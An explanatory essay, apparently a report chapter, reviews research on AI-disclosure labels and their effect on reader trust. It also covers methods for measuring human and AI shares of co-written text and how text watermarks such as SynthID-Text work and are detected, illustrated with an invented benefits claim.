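To protect people, a label needs to help readers tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones. Lin and Zhang, writing in the *Journal of Science Communication*, had 433 people judge correct and false science texts with and without an AI label. The label made the correct texts seem less credible and the false ones more credible. If the second official reacted in the same way, he would doubt the sentence about Oakes's pain and put more faith in the one about the shop, but one experiment on popular science is not enough to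 predict exactly that.

### What labels do to texts without one

Labels on some texts may affect how readers judge the rest. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes two earlier findings. In the implied truth effect, items without a warning gain credibility when fact-checkers put warnings on others, even if the researchers explain how they chose which items to label. In the "Replicant Effect", found in an experiment with Airbnb profiles, attributing a profile to AI reduced trust in it only when readers believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

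Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, measured the first kind of spillover for AI labels. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had generated or altered. One group saw no labels, and the others saw either "AI-generated" or "Misleading" on three of the six AI images. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 meant the event had definitely happened, either label lowered belief in the labelled image by about 0.09. Seeing labels on some images raised belief in the unlabelled ones by about 0.02.

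Labels raised belief in unlabelled images by 0.019, about a fifth of the 0.091 by which they lowered belief in labelled ones. At these rates, labelling one image and leaving five unlabelled would raise total belief about as much as it lowered it. This is a rough extrapolation, since the size of the increase may depend on how many labels people see. Most of the increase also seemed to go to real photographs, which makes the result less worrying. For unlabelled AI images it was only 0.011, which was not statistically significant.

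Larger experiments support the same conclusion. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two, with 11,044 people, in which labelling only some images made the unlabelled ones seem more authentic. Labels also reduced belief in the claims that accompanied AI images, including true claims. In an experiment described in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels on generated images made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made images. Readers seem to treat how an image was made as evidence of whether the claim it illustrates is true.

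All these experiments used images, so they offer only indirect evidence about letters and case files. Text without labels may also attract suspicion instead of extra trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) studies reviews on Amazon, where buyers cannot reliably check a book's origin and may doubt any title. Which reaction is more common probably depends on whether people expect labels. Once a law requires labels, readers can draw conclusions from a missing one.

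This is a problem for the human-review exemption, because a reader who takes a missing label to mean "no AI" will be wrong about every article that a model drafted and an editor checked. Oakes's letter came from a template, so if the office labelled only the letters that a model had drafted, he could wrongly conclude that no AI was used on his claim.

### Whether readers check the source

Lower trust would be useful if it led people to check. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) tested this at a research institute with 40 people, who each read four news articles in each of three sessions. The first session had no disclosure. In the other two, one group saw a single line at the top, such as "This article was largely generated with the help of an AI tool." The other group saw a paragraph listing what the tool had done, with a note that a human had reviewed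 the article and an email address for reporting errors.

After each article, readers could spend a token to see its source. They believed tokens were scarce, although they had enough for every article. At the end of each session, they said whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| Average result | No disclosure | One line | Detailed paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles whose source readers paid to see | 31% | 42% | 46% |
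| Trust in the outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Readers who would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

The increase in source-checking is the most encouraging result in this group of experiments, but the design was weak. The session without disclosure always came first, so some of the increase may have come from people getting used to the tokens. In interviews, four participants said they had spent a token to see how the system worked, and eight because they had reached the last article. Twenty-two mentioned interest in the topic, 19 mentioned trust and only four mentioned AI.

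A token also revealed little. It showed only the original news organisation's logo and the headline of its article, so a reader learned where the story came from but could not compare the two texts. The equivalent for Oakes's summary would be a note reading "Source: telephone interview". That would usefully remind the second official that a recording exists, but he would still have to decide to play it.

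The longer disclosure did not clearly lead to more checking than the single line. It made readers trust lifestyle articles less, though not political ones, and made them less willing to subscribe. Yet 22 of the 34 people whose answers the researchers analysed preferred it, because they felt it told them more and because its email address suggested that somebody was accountable. Most of those who preferred the single line wanted the option to open a fuller version.

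The other six participants did not notice or read the disclosure in at least one session, even though the researchers had told everyone to read it first. The share who miss it would presumably be higher outside a laboratory. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a photograph or an AI image, and the readers were poor at remembering afterwards which kind of picture they had seen. Oakes would at least have a stronger motive than those readers to read his letter closely.

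### Why lower trust may not lead to action

These findings can be consistent because trust, belief and action are different things. A person can think less of a writer for using AI and still accept what the text says, because it gives good reasons or because nothing else is available. The news readers in the laboratory gave lack of trust as their main reason for refusing to subscribe and curiosity as their main reason for looking at a source.

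Contesting also takes a claimant more time and trouble than marking an author down in a questionnaire, which takes one click. A claimant who trusts the office less may even be less likely to write to it, because he doesn't expect a fair answer.

The disclosure on a letter could lead Oakes to lose some respect for the caseworker, still believe that he had said something about walking 200 metres, and leave the letter in a drawer. Each reaction would fit the experimental results, and together they would leave him with less trust in the office and no benefit.

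The second official, by contrast, would lose only a few minutes by acting. If the label fails in his case, it is probably because he finds the summary just as persuasive with it and so has no reason to open the recording. An instruction to compare the disputed sentence with the recording would not depend on how he feels about AI.

### Whether anyone contests

Evidence of how people would respond to an AI decision comes mostly from what they say they would do. *Sue an algorithm?* is a news story about a survey experiment by RAND, an American research organisation. Participants imagined either a rejected job application or a genuine benefits claim that a person or an AI had flagged as possible fraud. They judged AI decisions to be more unfair, more error-prone and less transparent than identical human ones. But in the job scenario, 24.6% were willing to sue over the AI's decision and 27.5%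 over the human's. About 48% said they would complain, appeal or join a class action over the AI's decision.

Here too, harsher judgement did not make people more willing to act, at least in court. However, the scenarios concerned decisions made by AI, not drafts that a person signs. An official's signature may make a claimant slower to object, or quicker, because there is somebody to object to.

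Telling people that they can appeal does not greatly change their view either. For a working paper, Mengchen Dong and co-authors asked 3,249 people in the United States and Britain how much accuracy they would give up for faster AI decisions on benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that some participants also read about a hypothetical right of appeal to a human administrator, which raised trust slightly but did little to change their assessment of AI in the system. They had no claim in progress to appeal, so the study does not show whether they would have used the right.

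The same research is a good reason to distrust surveys of the general public on this subject. People who received benefits were less willing to accept AI in the benefits system than people who didn't. Non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants would be, and in the British part of the study they still misjudged this when a correct estimate earned them a bonus. Students or online volunteers who are asked in an experiment to imagine being refused a benefit may make the same kind of mistake.

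Experiments with imagined cases have other gaps. Participants lose nothing if they ignore the label, and they don't have to find a form, meet a deadline or explain a bad back to a stranger. They also lack the kind of private knowledge that Oakes has of his own walk to the shop, so these experiments may underestimate what people could do with a disclosure about a document describing their own lives. The experiments probably overestimate how many people would notice the disclosure. The EEG paper raises a further problem with questionnaires, because a lower rating after a label may reflect a change in what people see or only in what they are willing to say.

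Nobody appears to have run the most relevant experiment, though one may exist that is hard to find. It would take people who had received a real decision against them, tell a random half that a model had helped write the file, and count the appeals, complaints and corrections in each group. The closest studies measure perceived fairness, trust or intentions in cases where the participants have no stake.

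A benefits office could run it without much difficulty, because it sends the letters anyway. Some refused claimants would get the usual letter, some the line about AI tools, and some the summary itself with a deadline for corrections. Suppose that 5% of people contest the usual letter and the office wants to detect a rise to 7%. With the conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, it needs roughly

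7.84 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.02² ≈ 2,200 letters

in each group, or about 6,600 in all. The rates are invented, but a national scheme could reach that number quickly.

The office would need to check a random sample of summaries from each group against the recordings, including summaries that nobody contested. Counting appeals would not be enough, because a label could increase them just by alarming people. With the sample, the office could report what share of the harmful errors claimants had found and how many of those the second official had corrected.

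## Measuring who wrote what in a jointly written text

The shares of AI text that Nakano and colleagues showed their readers were invented. An office that wanted to print a true share would have to decide what it was a share of and how to measure it.

### What "how much" can mean

A claim about the degree of AI involvement might concern the share of words, the share of ideas, the order in which the person and the model wrote, or responsibility for the result. These often go together, but they do not in three more invented documents from the dispute over Oakes's claim.

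- Oakes writes his own appeal, including the wall and the bad day afterwards, and asks a chatbot to polish it. The chatbot rewords nearly every sentence but keeps every point.
- The second official asks a model for reasons to uphold the refusal, reads them, closes the window and types the same reasons in his own words.
- A fraud investigator writes 23 sentences about the claim and accepts one that her software suggests: "Mr Oakes accepted that his claim form was untrue."

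| Document | Words from the model | Ideas from the model | Order of writing | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakes's appeal | Most | Almost none | Person, then model | Oakes |
| The official's reasons | Almost none | Most | Model, then person | The official |
| The investigator's note | About 4% | One, the accusation | Person, then model, then person | The investigator |

A label based on words would count most against Oakes's appeal, although the argument is entirely his. The official's reasons would need no label. In the investigator's note, 4% of the words turn a disagreement about distance into an accusation of dishonesty. The last column doesn't vary with the model's share, because whoever signs a document is responsible for all of it. A percentage therefore can't express responsibility.

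Some researchers try to work out from the finished text who drafted it and who edited it. *RACE*, the method in *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026), sorts texts into four classes by who created them and who edited them. It infers the creator from the logical structure of the argument and the editor from the style of short passages. In principle, this could show that a model drafted the official's reasons, since he kept the model's structure and changed only the wording.

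Ideas are harder to count. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start from how surprising a text is. A language model assigns every text a probability, and an improbable text contains more information. They calculate the information in a model's output on its own, then again given what the person typed, and count the reduction as the person's contribution:

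human contribution = (I(y) − I(y | x)) / I(y)

Here *x* is the person's input, *y* is the output, and *I* is the negative logarithm of the probability. If an output contains 400 bits of information on its own but only 100 given the person's notes, the person contributed 75%.

As expected, the measure fell when the researchers gave models a summary instead of a finished text to polish, and fell further when they gave only a title. It also matched human judgments on 95.93% of 1,500 pairs of texts. But the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, so this result is weak evidence about close cases.

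The measure would probably give Oakes most of the credit for his appeal, which is right. But it would weight the investigator's accusation by how improbable its wording was, not by what it could do to Oakes. The human share of his interview summary would be high whether or not the wall was missing, because the input is the transcript, which makes most of the summary easy to predict. The calculation also needs the person's input. From the finished text alone, Xie and colleagues can estimate only the minimum a person must have contributed.

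### How researchers know who wrote what

To test a measure like this, researchers need texts whose history they already know. Keystroke logs record that history most directly. The best-known set, *CoAuthor* (2022), is now dated because its 63 writers worked with GPT-3. According to *Ink and Algorithm* (2024), *CoAuthor* contains 1,445 sessions (830 stories and 615 argumentative essays), and its log stores 17 pieces of information about every event, including the event's source and time.

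*Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration* (2024) reports that writers requested an average of 11.8 suggestions per text from the model and accepted 72.3% of them, or eight or nine per text, yet wrote 72.6% of the text by length. Any one of the accepted suggestions could have decided where a story went, but the log records when each suggestion arrived and not which ones mattered.

Researchers can produce mixed texts more easily by instructing models to edit documents that people wrote. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) made 279,000 edited versions of 1,000 documents, using three models, 31 instructions and three target amounts of change. They know exactly what each model changed, but nobody in the experiment undid a bad edit or asked for another, as a real writer would.

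In other collections, paid experts correct the model's text, which is closer to what Oakes's caseworker did. *Beemo* (2024) found that the core content of a model's answer stayed much the same even when experts changed a large share of the wording. *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance* (2024) timed 800 expert edits of answers to accounting questions. According to the literature review in Kirichenko's *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a measure based on file compression had a correlation of 0.81 with those editing times, against 0.59 to 0.68 for a standard count of changes. The amount of changed text is therefore only a rough guide even to the editor's effort.

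### From two classes to a score for each word

The first AI-text detectors classified text as either human or AI. Shan and colleagues show why this works badly on edited text. A simple classifier using only 14 features of style distinguished fully generated text from human text with over 90% accuracy in most tests, largely because the generated text had a more varied vocabulary and more evenly spread words. Text that a model had only edited did not show this pattern, and the features were much worse at separating it from human writing.

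Detectors can also err the other way. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which two-class detectors often flagged AI-polished writing as AI-generated. Depending on the detector, Oakes's polished appeal might be labelled entirely his or entirely AI-generated.

One early remedy was to add a third class for mixed text, alongside human-written and machine-written. MixSet, a 2024 collection of texts that people and models had edited or written together, is an example from this period. The third class still groups a letter with one corrected comma with a letter that a model completely rewrote.

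EditLens gives a score instead. Three of its four authors work at Pangram Labs, which sells detectors. It is built for texts that a model has reworded throughout, so that every sentence is partly a person's, rather than for texts in which each passage has one author. The researchers collected human-written reviews, stories, news and web articles from before 2022. They had three commercial models edit these texts, following 303 different instructions, and also write fully generated counterparts.

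The researchers measured how far each edited text was from the original. One measure compares the overall meaning of the two texts, and another counts the phrases in the edited text that have a close match in the original. The researchers trained a language model to predict this distance using only the edited text. Three people experienced with AI writing judged which of two versions a model had edited more. They agreed moderately with each other and with the distance measures, at about 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

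*MIXDETECT* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) scores every word separately. During training, the program compares the edited text with the original. Unchanged words count as unedited, replacements score higher the further their meaning is from the original word, and inserted words get the maximum score. The detector then estimates, from the edited text alone, the scope of the editing (the share of words affected) and its intensity (how much those words changed), and multiplies the two.

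Lightly editing 80% of the words, at an intensity of 0.25, gives an overall score of 0.20, the same as completely rewriting 20% of them. Measuring scope (the share of words changed) and intensity separately preserves the difference between the two cases. Given a randomly chosen edited word and a randomly chosen unedited word, MixDetect scores the edited one higher about 88.5% of the time.

The table shows how well four detectors sort texts into human, edited and generated. A detector's F1 score for a class combines the share of that class's texts it finds with the share of its labels for that class that are correct. The scores shown are averages across the three classes, called macro-F1, and a perfect score is 1.

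| Detector | Main test set | Emails, a type of text not used in training | Text from a model not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram, a two-class detector | 0.70 | | |
| GPTZero, a three-class detector | 0.73 | | |
| EditLens | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| MixDetect | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

EditLens misclassified about one text in ten on the main test set, and did worst on edited texts. Bao and colleagues report a large lead over EditLens on emails, 0.865 against 0.674, but they tested a smaller version. The larger version scored 0.866 in its developers' own test, so the word-by-word method has no clear advantage there.

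MixDetect seems to respond to AI editing rather than to revision in general. In 86 sets of student-style arguments, its average score was about 0.011 both before and after a person revised the text, but 0.594 after a model did. It is less reliable when a person corrects a model's text, as the caseworker did. After experts edited the answers in *Beemo*, its score fell in only 66.5% of cases, or 70.4% if its training had included fully generated text. The corresponding figures were higher, at 96.8% and 78.0%, for passages from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), which professional writers had edited.

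### Omissions and small insertions

A more basic limit is that these measures can miss deletions. MixDetect's training labels apply to words in the edited text, so a word that the model removed has no label. Thai and colleagues note that their phrase measure is similar, because every phrase left after a deletion still has a match. If a tool shortened the caseworker's own notes by cutting the sentence about the wall, that measure would score the result as unedited. The measure of overall meaning could register the cut, but a single score for the document would not show what was removed.

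Small insertions can go undetected too. To avoid penalising corrected typing errors, Thai and colleagues label a training text as human if the phrase measure puts its distance from the original at 0.06 or less. The accusation in the investigator's note is one sentence in 24. If the sentences are of similar length, the distance would be about 0.04, or slightly more after counting phrases that overlap the sentence's edges, so the note would probably count as entirely human. The threshold is reasonable for ignoring a student's spelling corrections, but it is too high to protect a person whom a single added sentence accuses of lying.

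Commercial detectors now grade how much AI contributed to a text. The Decoder's *Pangram 3.0 AI text detector claims up to 99.98% accuracy* describes four categories: fully human, slightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted and fully generated. Even if the accuracy claim holds for Pangram's own tests, the label "slightly AI-assisted" would cover both a spell-checked letter and the investigator's note.

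### What else can change the verdict

Kirichenko tested how far a detector's result depends on things other than who wrote the text. He had four AI systems write Russian texts on 45 tasks, varying the instructions for the same task. He then scored 1,079 of these texts and 803 human texts from before 2022, using a fixed index of style, a trained classifier, a measure of how predictable a language model found the text, and a model acting as judge.

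When the writing model was instructed to avoid typical features of machine text, three methods rated its output as less machine-like, while the judge rated it as slightly more machine-like. The shifts were mostly small, and the classifier's result covered only a third of the tasks. Still, four measures of the same property should at least move in the same direction.

The mixture of sources was a more serious problem. In the typical test, a classifier using only the name of the platform or channel a text came from could perfectly separate machine texts from human ones, because the two came from different places. It then labelled every human text from an unfamiliar source as machine-written. EditLens and MixDetect partly avoid this problem because their edited and human texts share the same originals, but a benefits office would still be an unfamiliar source for them.

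False alarms were also more common in formal writing. Kirichenko's classifier typically flagged 3.8% of human texts and 6.6% of academic papers, but in its worst test it flagged 52% of the papers. He could not separate the effect of formal style from that of the academic genre, and his classifier is much simpler than a commercial product. But official letters are formal too, and the people most likely to be accused, such as claimants who write appeals from a template, may have no way to prove they wrote the text themselves.

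Removing formatting can change a classifier's verdict on whether a machine wrote a text, even when the wording stays the same. When Kirichenko removed the bold type from one machine-written text, the software that prepared it for analysis stopped treating some lines as headings. The estimated probability of machine origin then fell from at least 0.97 to at most 0.23 in all six versions of the classifier that he could apply. The same kind of change flipped only about 2% of verdicts across 60 texts, but it can happen by accident, because copying a summary from one office program to another often strips its formatting.

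Bao and colleagues warn against using MixDetect as the sole basis for a high-stakes decision about a person. An office could more safely use such a detector to estimate how heavily its staff edit drafts across thousands of files, after checking the detector on files with a known history.

### What writers say about their own texts

An alternative is to ask the writer. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) studied how people credit a model without being given rules for doing so. In their first study, 30 people prepared four postcards about an imaginary visit to New York. They wrote one without help. For the others, GPT-3 supplied a text they could edit by up to 30 words, three texts to choose from, or a single text to accept unchanged. They then posted the cards on a blog-style website and filled in a blank author field.

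When the researchers asked who each text should belong to, people tended to assign the GPT-3 cards to the AI. Yet for each of the three kinds of AI-assisted card, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned AI in the author box. Draxler and colleagues call this mismatch the AI ghostwriter effect. Seventeen participants thought labelling such texts should not be compulsory, and some compared the model to a tool or a human ghostwriter.

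The second study gave 96 people two ready-made cards, one supposedly by an AI and the other supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, though GPT-3 had written both. This time people chose the author from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3", "Sasha" and their own name. Seventy-one credited the AI and 79 credited the ghostwriter. Feeling that a text belonged to the AI correlated only weakly (0.24) with crediting the AI.

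For cards that people accepted unchanged, credit to the AI rose from 23% with an empty box to 74% with a menu. The samples and instructions also differed, so the menu may not explain the whole increase, but an office could easily copy it. Postcards about imaginary trips are a poor guide to official files, where a caseworker may have rules to follow and more to lose by admitting that she used a model.

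How a person uses the model also affects whether the text feels like their own. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) found that people who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the resulting stories. It also describes research in which people felt more ownership when they worked a model's suggestions into the text by hand than when software inserted them. The official who retyped the model's reasons may therefore sincerely believe the reasons are his own, and a detector would find little of the model's wording as evidence against this.

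Writers and readers also disagree about which uses of AI should be disclosed. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* reports an experiment in which 727 people judged imagined cases as either readers or writers. Readers thought disclosure more necessary overall. When the writer had let the AI take the lead instead of steering it, readers saw a greater need for disclosure and writers saw less. A rule that asks staff to declare "significant" AI use would leave this judgement to writers, who see less need to disclose.

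A writer can reliably report simple facts at the time, such as whether the software produced a draft before she started. A percentage is harder to report reliably, especially later, since people in the memory experiment by Zindulka and colleagues often forgot after a week who had supplied what. To get a usable answer, the office should ask about specific steps while the file is open, and offer a list of answers instead of an empty box.

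### Influence on the decision

Even a perfect detector or a perfectly honest writer would not settle how much the model influenced the outcome, and signs of heavy editing can be misleading. Kirichenko describes an experiment by Baumler and colleagues in which 81 people edited model-written text. Their edits moved it towards their own style, but it stayed closer to the model's style than to what they wrote unaided. Someone who looked only at the edits would see a person taking control of the text, and would need to compare it with the person's independent writing to see how much of the model remained.

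To measure the model's influence across many files, an office could have caseworkers summarise a random sample of interviews without it. The office could then give these summaries and the model's summaries of the same interviews to different officials, and count how often their decisions differed. It would also need pairs in which people wrote both summaries, because two caseworkers don't always agree either. In an invented example, if decisions differed in 12% of the mixed pairs and 8% of the human pairs, the model would account for about four percentage points of the disagreement. This result would describe the system as a whole, not Oakes's file.

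For a single file, saying where the model contributed is more useful than saying how much. The office could truthfully tell Oakes that the model wrote 22 of the summary's 24 sentences, but he would not learn from this that the refusal rests on one of those 22.

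## Watermarks and provenance records on partly AI-written text

A detector that uses only the finished text can only estimate where it came from. Watermarks and provenance records avoid this guesswork because software creates them while the document is being written. EU law now requires the benefits office's software supplier to mark Oakes's summary, so it matters what a mark on those 24 sentences could show, and to whom.

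### How a secret key steers the choice of words

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and 100 tokens make roughly 75 English words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the model has written "He manages the pain with over-the-counter" and three words could come next.

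The simplest kind of watermark changes the probabilities of a model's next token. The software uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select a "green list" of favoured tokens from the vocabulary, then raises the model's raw scores for those tokens before picking one. *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text* (Ye, 2026) includes an example, with invented probabilities, in which a boost of 2 makes a favoured token about 7.4 times as likely relative to the others.

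| Next word | Model's own probability | On the green list? | Probability after the boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| tablets | 50% | No | 17% |
| medication | 30% | Yes | 76% |
| painkillers | 20% | No | 7% |

The list changes at every step, so the key may favour "medication" in one sentence and "tablets" in the next. A reader notices nothing odd, but someone with the key can rebuild each list and count the favoured tokens in the text.

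The boost has little effect where one word is nearly certain. After "a distance of about 200", the model might give "metres" a probability of 99%. Even if the key favours an alternative with the other 1%, "metres" still comes next 93% of the time. Distances, dates and names therefore carry less of the mark than the phrases around them. The mark also doesn't show whether the text is accurate. Oakes never mentioned over-the-counter remedies, but the key marks that invented detail just as well as it would an accurate one.

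SynthID-Text, which Google uses in its Gemini models, runs a tournament instead. As Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) describe in *Watermarks Without Verification*, the software draws several candidate tokens using the model's own probabilities. It then uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a number, called its g-value. The candidates compete in rounds, with the higher g-value advancing each time, and the final winner is added to the text. More rounds make the watermark stronger.

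A simplified tournament shows how this can leave a trace without favouring any word overall. Suppose that "tablets" and "medication" each have a probability of 50%, that g-values are either 0 or 1, and that there is one round between two randomly drawn candidates. If "tablets" has a g-value of 1 and "medication" has 0, "tablets" wins unless both draws are "medication", so its chance is 75%. If the g-values are reversed, its chance is 25%. If they are equal, it stays at 50%. Averaged over all the g-values the key might produce, "tablets" still appears half the time. But the winning word has a g-value of 1 in 62.5% of cases, compared with 50% in text written without the key, and a detector can look for that difference.

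Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares the watermark to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves are just as unpredictable to the players, but someone who knows which digits they used can check the game against them afterwards.

SynthID-Text also has a mode that alters the model's probabilities. This mode slightly lowers text quality in exchange for a stronger watermark, according to a Nature Asia summary of the 2024 paper that introduced the method. In the mode that leaves the probabilities unchanged, results from about 20 million Gemini responses suggested no loss of quality.

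### The detector's score, and how human text dilutes it

A SynthID-Text detector can average the g-values of all the tokens. The arithmetic is easier to follow for a green list. Suppose that a fraction γ of the vocabulary is on the list at each step. In text written without the key, each token has a chance γ of being on its list, so the number of favoured tokens among T follows a binomial distribution with mean γT and standard deviation √(Tγ(1−γ)). If the detector counts g favoured tokens, its score is

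z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of favoured tokens exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose γ is 0.5, so human tokens are favoured half the time, and 65% of the model's tokens are favoured (an invented figure). A 400-token text written entirely by the model should then have 260 favoured tokens, where chance would give 200. The standard deviation is 10, so z = 6.0.

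| Length of text | Tokens from the model | Favoured tokens expected | z | Unmarked texts scoring as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | 260 | 6.0 | About one in a billion |
| 400 | 100 | 215 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 400 | 20 (one sentence) | 203 | 0.3 | 38% |
| 6,400 | 1,600 | 3,440 | 6.0 | About one in a billion |

The first and last rows have the same score, although the model wrote all of one text and a quarter of the other. With these figures the formula reduces to

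z = 0.3 × (model's share of the tokens) × √T

so halving the model's share has the same effect on the score as cutting the text to a quarter of its length. A score of 6 is strong evidence that a marked model took part, but it doesn't show how much the model wrote. Someone who knows the length could work backwards to a share, but only by knowing how strongly the model's tokens lean towards the green list. That varies with the subject and with later edits.

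A watermark detector with a 1% false alarm rate on unmarked texts would have a threshold of about z = 2.33. For the average score to reach that threshold, the model must have written 39% of a 400-token text or 10% of a 6,400-token one.

This measure works badly on the three documents in the dispute over Oakes's claim. If each has 24 sentences of 20 tokens, Oakes's appeal, which a chatbot only polished, could score as high as 6.6. The second official's reasons, which he took from a model and typed in his own words, would score about 0. The fraud investigator's note would score only 0.3, although the one sentence she accepted from the software is an accusation that Oakes lied. At one such sentence in 24, her note would need to be about 35,000 tokens long to reach the threshold.

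The watermark also does not depend on a sentence's meaning. Li Xiang, first author of the technical report on OpenAI's watermark, told China Science Daily that current watermarks register only the statistical relation between words and the key, so they cannot distinguish text that a model wrote from text that a person wrote and a model polished (樊 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*).

### Finding and counting the marked passages

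Scoring each sentence separately would not solve this, because an auditor who picked the highest-scoring sentence would usually pick the wrong one. The investigator's borrowed sentence would be expected to have 13 favoured tokens out of 20, which gives a z of 1.3, compared with 0.3 for the whole note. But an ordinary human sentence of that length has 13 or more about 13% of the time, so in about 96% of notes at least one of the other 23 sentences would score as high.

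Longer watermarked passages are easier to find. Bonnerjee, Roy and Karmakar (2025), in *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models*, treat a watermarked passage as a stretch in which the average score rises and later falls back, as the number of cases does in an epidemic. In one example, a news item about Ebola, only tokens 70 to 100 are watermarked, and the scores visibly rise there. Their program finds several such stretches in one text, and in their tests it was faster and more accurate than other methods. It would suit Oakes's summary, because the caseworker's two corrections left long runs of the model's wording intact.

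Things get harder when a person's edits are scattered through the text. Blanchet, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Watermark Localization in Mixed-Source Large Language Model Texts*, compare three aims:

- *Detection* means establishing that some marked tokens survive somewhere in the text.
- *Discovery* means pointing to some of them with hardly any false alarms.
- *Classification* means sorting every token correctly into marked and unmarked, with hardly any errors of either kind.

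They prove that discovery is strictly harder than detection, so an auditor can be certain that a file contains marked words and still be unable to point to one reliably. Classification is impossible at every level of editing they consider, because a method that catches nearly all the marked tokens must accept some with weak evidence, and this brings in too many unmarked ones. The proofs cover very long texts, a different watermark from SynthID-Text, and methods that judge each token by its own score, so they don't apply to methods that pool neighbouring tokens, as Bonnerjee and colleagues do. Still, a watermark alone is unlikely to show who wrote each word.

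Chen (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Counting*, examines a further difficulty with counting marked tokens when a writing assistant suggests words. The writer may have accepted a suggestion, rejected it and asked for another, or kept one only because it matched the word she already had in mind. These histories can produce the same text, and a provider that kept no log of requests can't use the key to distinguish them. Any trustworthy count can therefore certify only the number that all of these histories share.

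Chen's program, CountScan, gives a minimum number of matches for any passage, even one that an auditor chooses after reading, which guards against the error of picking the highest-scoring sentence. In a check on human documents with two language models, a bound meant for a single passage overclaimed in 56.4% and 70.8% of documents when applied to the highest-scoring one. CountScan did so in at most 0.2%. But its guarantees can be modest. In a simulation with a deliberately difficult history, it could certify at least 2.5% of the positions in every document of 10,000 positions. Oakes's file is far shorter, and the minimum would not show whether the certified words mattered.

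Watermarks are more promising for questions about many documents. Ye estimates what share of a collection came from a watermarked model, even when the text has been edited by an unknown amount. On text from two small models, when the true share was 20%, the method gave a range of about 14% to 38%. A regulator could use a range like this to test an office's statement that it doesn't use AI. But the method excludes documents assembled from several sources, as many case files are.

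### The marks that providers now use

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would mark their text to comply with EU rules. Nemecek and colleagues note that users have no way to turn the mark off. Anthropic applies it worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. The company says the mark identifies no user or organisation, and that a check for it can show only that Claude was probably involved at some point.

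In early December, Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with text marks, including several that predate the rule. It says the mark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes certain settings, including *temperature*, which controls how readily the software departs from the most likely word. This could matter for official documents, because a firm that wants the same summary from a transcript every time has a reason to lower the temperature, which leaves the watermark key fewer word choices to influence.

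The page also lists cases in which a mark may mislead. Someone may have used Claude only to proofread, translate or summarise another person's work. Conversely, a passage may be too short to carry a reliable signal, or someone may have mixed the marked text into other writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed out that press officers who use Claude to tidy their own releases could add an AI signature to them. Anthropic later explained that the risk is smaller when Claude corrects only the grammar, because it chooses so few words that the mark may not be detectable. But a translation carries the full mark. If Oakes had written his appeal in another language and had Claude translate it, the text would look like Claude's even though every argument was his.

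The announcement caused a public argument, but most of it was not about the people whom documents describe. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic's 'Watermark' Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) objected that a tool should never give up "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues. Nemecek and colleagues found four recurring complaints online: that the mark damages quality, that it secretly identifies users, that anyone can remove it, and that nobody can escape it. The last two contradict each other. Some users cancelled their subscriptions, and within a week more than 10,000 people had starred a removal tool that nobody had shown to work.

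Nemecek and colleagues tested the complaint that watermarking lowers quality. They used the open version of SynthID-Text because outsiders cannot switch the watermark on and off in Claude. They gave 500 open-ended questions to each of two public models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and generated one watermarked answer and two unwatermarked answers to every question, using different random starts for the unwatermarked pair. The watermarked answers differed from the unwatermarked ones no more than the two unwatermarked answers differed from each other. On programming problems, one model did about three percentage points worse with the watermark and the other did no worse.

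Their detection results were less reassuring. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unmarked answers, the detector caught 39% of marked answers at 200 tokens. At 400 tokens it caught 59% for one model and 56% for the other. On code it did barely better than chance. The researchers used a simple detector that averages the g-values, and a better one might catch more.

By these figures, the invented lean of 65% was generous. Detection of about 57% at 400 tokens corresponds to an average score of roughly 2.5, compared with 6.0 in the example. If the model had written only a quarter of such a text, the score would average about 0.6, and the detector would catch it less than 5% of the time. These are rough estimates, because the conversion assumes that every text carries an equally strong mark, which isn't true. Oakes's summary is long enough to give the detector slightly better than even odds,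 but the test used open-ended questions. Summarising a transcript probably leaves the model less freedom over its words, which would lower those odds.

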